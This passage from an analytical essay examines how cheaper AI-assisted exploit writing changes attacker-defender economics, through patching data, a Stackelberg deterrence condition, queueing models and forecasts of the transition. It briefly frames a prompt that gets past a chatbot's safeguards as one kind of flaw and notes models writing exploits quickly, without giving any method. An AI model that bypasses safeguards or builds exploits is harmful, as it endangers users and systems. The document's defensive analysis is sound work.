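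The figures for the first half of 2026 are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that were exploited by publication day fell back to 23 per cent, but the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier periods. If the first evidence appeared soon after the first attack, an organisation that patched everything in 43 days would have fixed more than half of the exploited flaws before they were attacked.

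Faster exploit writing increases the risk most for users who patch quickly. Suppose an attacker starts writing an exploit on the day a patch comes out, and users install the patch at a steady rate. The table compares the 22 days that writing an exploit took in the RAND data with the half day it took Mythos Preview.

| Half of machines patched within | Exposure per machine, exploit ready in 22 days | Exposure per machine, exploit ready in half a day |
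|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 44 days | 62 days |
| 5 days | 8 hours | 6.7 days |

The slow organisation's exposure rises by about 40 per cent, while the quick one's rises twentyfold. Patching within a week used to be almost as good as patching at once, because few attackers had an exploit by then. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue on similar grounds that organisations that lag behind today will have to become faster than today's best defenders. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In response to the pressure to patch faster, the US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal agencies to patch some of the most dangerous flaws within three days.

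### When an attacker gives up

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a condition for how fast defenders must find and fix flaws to make the search unprofitable. The condition is for AI systems, where the flaw may be a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, but the economic part would apply to any software.

The defender first decides how quickly to find flaws and how quickly to repair them. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to spend. (Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.) The two sides then race to find a single flaw. If the defender wins, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker wins, the exploit earns money until the defender repairs the flaw. An attacker who spends effort a expects a profit of

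(v / μ) × [r × a / (r × a + m)] − c × a.

The defender discovers flaws at rate m and repairs them at rate μ, where a rate of 0.1 a day means an average wait of ten days. The attacker gains v for each day of access. Each unit of effort costs c and finds the flaw at rate r; c and r had other meanings in the break-even condition. The first part of the formula is the value of winning, and the part in square brackets is the chance of winning.

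The first small amount of effort is the most productive, because each addition raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. If even that first amount costs more than it brings in, the attacker does best to stay away. This happens when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

Suppose the defender takes ten days on average to find the flaw and ten to repair it, so m and μ are both 0.1 and their product is 0.01. The attacker gains $1,000 a day, r is 0.01 and a unit of effort costs $2,000. The threshold is 1,000 × 0.01 / 2,000, or 0.005. The product is above it, so the attacker gives up. With a full unit of effort, the attacker would find the flaw first about 9 per cent of the time and gain $10,000. That is worth $909 on average, less than the $2,000 the effort costs.

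If a better model cuts the cost of effort to $200, the threshold rises to 0.05 and the attacker enters the race. The most profitable choice is to buy about 12 units for $2,470. The chance of compromise is then

1 − √(m × μ × c / (v × r)),

which comes to 55 per cent, and the attacker's expected profit is about $3,060. The defender is exactly as good as before. The next table shows how it could respond.

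| Cost of effort | Average time to find | Average time to repair | Chance of compromise | Expected days of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10 days | 10 days | 0% | 0 |
| $200 | 10 days | 10 days | 55% | 5.5 |
| $200 | 5 days | 10 days | 37% | 3.7 |
| $200 | 10 days | 5 days | 37% | 1.8 |
| $200 | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 0% | 0 |
| $200 | 10 days | 2 days | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either rate cuts the chance of compromise to 37 per cent, but doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each intrusion. To restore deterrence, the defender can speed up both activities by a factor of about 2.2 or one of them by a factor of five. If extra speed costs the same for both, improving them equally is cheapest. Otherwise, the defender should put more into the cheaper one. Because the two rates multiply, a defender exactly at the threshold needs to become only about 3.2 times as fast at each task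 to offset a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs.

Defenders can also restore deterrence by changing the other terms. Isolation might cut the attacker's gain from $1,000 a day to $200, which has the same effect as defenders finding the flaw five times as fast. Mitigations help by lowering r.

### When deterrence costs too much

A company that could deter an attacker may still do better by accepting some risk. Suppose the defender in the example loses $5,000 for each day the attacker has access, and keeps its repair time at ten days. At the lower cost of attack, it expects to lose about $27,600. To deter the attacker by discovery alone, it would have to raise its discovery rate from 0.1 to 0.5 a day.

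If that costs $50,000 per unit of rate, or $20,000 in all, deterrence is barely worth buying. At $60,000 per unit it would cost $24,000, which is still less than the loss it prevents, but the company would do better to stop at a rate of about 0.35. It would then spend $14,800 and expect to lose another $8,300, for a total of $23,100.

When attacks get cheaper, the defender needs more speed, but the highest price worth paying for it falls. In the example, that price fell from $500,000 to $50,000 per unit of rate when the cost of the attacker's effort fell from $2,000 to $200. In Majumdar and Chavan's own simulations, which use arbitrary units, the best response to the cheapest attacks was to put all the new money into repair. Attackers still got in, but for less than half as long as when the defender could improve only discovery.

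### How far the condition carries over to real software

It is optimistic to assume that a flaw will be repaired ten days after an attacker starts using it. In the RAND data, a private exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. With a repair time that long, the chance of compromise in the original example is 91 per cent even when effort costs $2,000. To deter the attacker, the defender would have to find the flaw within two hours, on average. Exploits used conspicuously against many victims are presumably detected much sooner, so ten days may be reasonable for a criminal campaign but not for careful espionage.

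The example also assumes that a repair reaches every user at once. Suppose instead that nine users in ten are protected after ten days and the rest after a year. The exploit's average life rises from 10 days to 45.5, and an attacker paying $2,000 per unit of effort, who previously gave up, now succeeds 34 per cent of the time. Releasing the patch can even add attackers, because people who were not searching for the flaw can use the patch to find it.

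If a program has twenty equally findable flaws instead of one, a unit of the attacker's effort is about twenty times as likely to find one, so the threshold in the first example rises from 0.005 to 0.1. The defender would then need to find and repair each flaw in about three days instead of ten. As in Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian, this favours removing whole classes of flaws.

A defence that makes the search unprofitable for one criminal gang makes it unprofitable for all similar gangs, however many there are. But an intelligence agency may value a day of access a hundred times as much as a gang does, and the threshold for deterring it would be a hundred times as high, so most companies could at best hope to deter the gangs.

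To be deterred, the attacker must also know how fast the defender is. Without published figures on coverage, an attacker may underestimate the defender, search anyway and lose money, and the defender still has to deal with the attack. A quick company could gain by publishing its repair times, though a slow one would reveal its weakness.

Majumdar and Chavan assume the attacker pays for the whole search in advance. Someone running AI agents can stop paying once an agent finds the flaw or the maker patches it. This lowers the real cost of a search, so their published condition probably makes deterrence look a little easier than it is.

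### Many flaws waiting for repair

Cosandal and colleagues model the many-flaw case as a queue. New flaws keep appearing, the defender finds each one after a random delay, and a team patches them one at a time in order of discovery. Meanwhile, each flaw can attract attackers, and active attackers attract more, for example by sharing a working exploit.

How long a flaw waits to be patched depends mainly on the team's spare capacity, which is the number of flaws it can patch in a week minus the number that arrive. A team that can patch 10 a week and receives 8 has a spare capacity of 2, and a flaw takes half a week on average from joining the queue to being patched. If arrivals rise to 9, the average doubles to a week. If they rise to 10, the queue grows without limit. A modest increase in discoveries can therefore greatly lengthen delays for a team that was already busy.

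Cosandal and colleagues prove that the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which attackers multiply is lower than both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity. Their main example uses arbitrary units. The last two rows below apply their formula to other cases.

| | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
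|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides twice as capable | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| Same, with the defender's effort rebalanced | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | About 4 |
| Attackers twice as capable, defender three times | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.20 | About 2 |

In the example, doubling both sides' abilities makes things much worse for the defender. The number of attackers grows at the rate they arrive minus the rate they finish and leave. Only the arrival rate doubles, so growth more than triples. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold for the same reason, but the discovery rate only doubles, and attackers overtake it.

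The third row uses the same total defensive effort as the second. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed sum of the discovery and patching rates, the best plan is to match the patching rate to the rate at which flaws arrive, then split the remainder equally between discovery and patching. Here, that reduces the number of exploits per flaw from unbounded to about four, compared with 34 at the start. The result assumes that a unit of discovery takes as much effort as a unit of patching. Most open-source maintainers have backlogs, which puts them in the opposite position from the defender in the second row, so they would do better to spend an extra hour on repair.

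The average number of attacks per flaw is unbounded because a few flaws go unpatched for a very long time while attackers multiply, not because every flaw is attacked endlessly. In reality, victims run out and attackers lose interest. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the average can stay finite. The first version is more useful as a warning that a busy defender can be close to a sharp deterioration without noticing.

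The queue is too favourable to defenders in one respect, because it assumes that extremely long delays are very rare. An earlier model, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), used real repair data and found that patching times have a heavy tail, meaning that a noticeable share of repairs take far longer than average. It also found that equal improvements in attack and defence can raise the rate of successful exploits, so this result doesn't depend on attackers attracting one another.

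### Who gains when both sides' costs fall?

The answer may change as costs keep falling. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, consider a program with N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, a defender independently finds D and fixes them all, and nobody adds new ones. Until one side has found everything, the attacker is left with an average of

A × (N − D) / N

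usable zero-days. The next table gives the result for ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column changes one assumption and lets the defender fix only 60 per cent of what it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all its finds | If it fixes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

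More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because each side finds flaws the other misses. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both helps the defender, and a complete search leaves the attacker with no flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern when they allowed for diminishing returns and for overlap between the two sides' finds. They suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, and this overlap favours the defender.

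The last column shows how much the defender's eventual advantage depends on repair. When the defender fixes 60 per cent of the flaws it finds, more searching helps the attacker until the search is almost complete, and a complete search on both sides leaves four usable flaws. New code has a similar effect, because it keeps adding flaws that neither side has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this, and expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

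Defenders have some advantages that the formula leaves out. The best is that a software maker can search before release. A flaw fixed then needs no patch, which attackers could study to find the flaw and users might not install. Defenders can also use more of what a search produces. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a test case, a suggested patch or a clear report is valuable to a maintainer, whereas an attacker needs a working exploit. For this reason, they expect defenders to get most of the near-term benefit, provided maintainers can keep up with the repairs.

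Makers of closed-source software also have the advantage of holding the source code, but that advantage has shrunk. Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and Carlini and colleagues used this ability to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

Early access to the best models gives selected defenders a temporary advantage. If AISI is right that downloadable models trail the leading ones by 4 to 7 months, they have about that long to find the flaws, patch them and get the patches installed. The median organisation takes 43 days just to install patches, and the backlog of unrepaired findings suggests that defenders spent much of their head start waiting for repairs.

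Attackers need only one usable flaw, and they can choose the victim after finding it. If they are too late to attack a company that patches in three days, they can attack one that patches in three months. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can't represent this because it has a single defender who fixes a flaw for everyone. Murphy and Stone think people debating attack and defence usually overlook it too, because they assume that organisations will respond to a growing threat by spending more. Many organisations had relied on the shortage of skilled attackers, which was a fairly reasonable gamble while the shortage lasted.

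Asking which side AI favours may therefore be of limited use. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the "balance" can refer to spending, damage, difficulty or the incentive to attack, and argues that the practical aim is to shift it towards defence, wherever it now stands. These measures can also move in different directions. For example, Google might become much harder to attack in the same year that regional hospitals suffer more intrusions.

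### Anthropic's forecast

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues predicted that defenders would gain the advantage after a difficult transition. They thought attackers might benefit in the short term if AI companies released models carelessly, but that defenders would eventually use the models more efficiently to fix bugs before code ships. They compared the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers and which are now an important part of defence.

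The comparison with fuzzing is encouraging but imperfect. Böhme and Falk found that running a fuzzer at scale protects defenders, but that protection doesn't hold once a better model is available, so defenders have to repeat the search with each new generation of models. Models have also written exploits from patches in half a day, which fuzzers didn't do.

In the forecast, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, attackers gain first and defenders later. But the curve depends on the amount of searching rather than the date, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how long the transition will last. Anthropic's optimism should be treated with caution because it sells the models it expects defenders to use, though it has less to gain from predicting a hard transition.

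Early evidence of the transition is mixed. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery by mid-2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. He judged the impact so far "real but modest". Saxe's later figures, which run to September, are more worrying because the number of exploited flaws in the most dangerous group had more than tripled. The two counts cover different flaws and different months, so both could be right.

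The transition will probably be short for software whose maker searches for flaws before release and updates every copy automatically, but it could be very long for organisations that install patches by hand. Murphy and Stone cite evidence that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack, which suggests that many will act only after one. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible and fixes that don't require a restart. These would help the slowest organisations most, because nobody would have to decide to install the patch, but they wouldn't help old equipment whose maker has stopped issuing patches.
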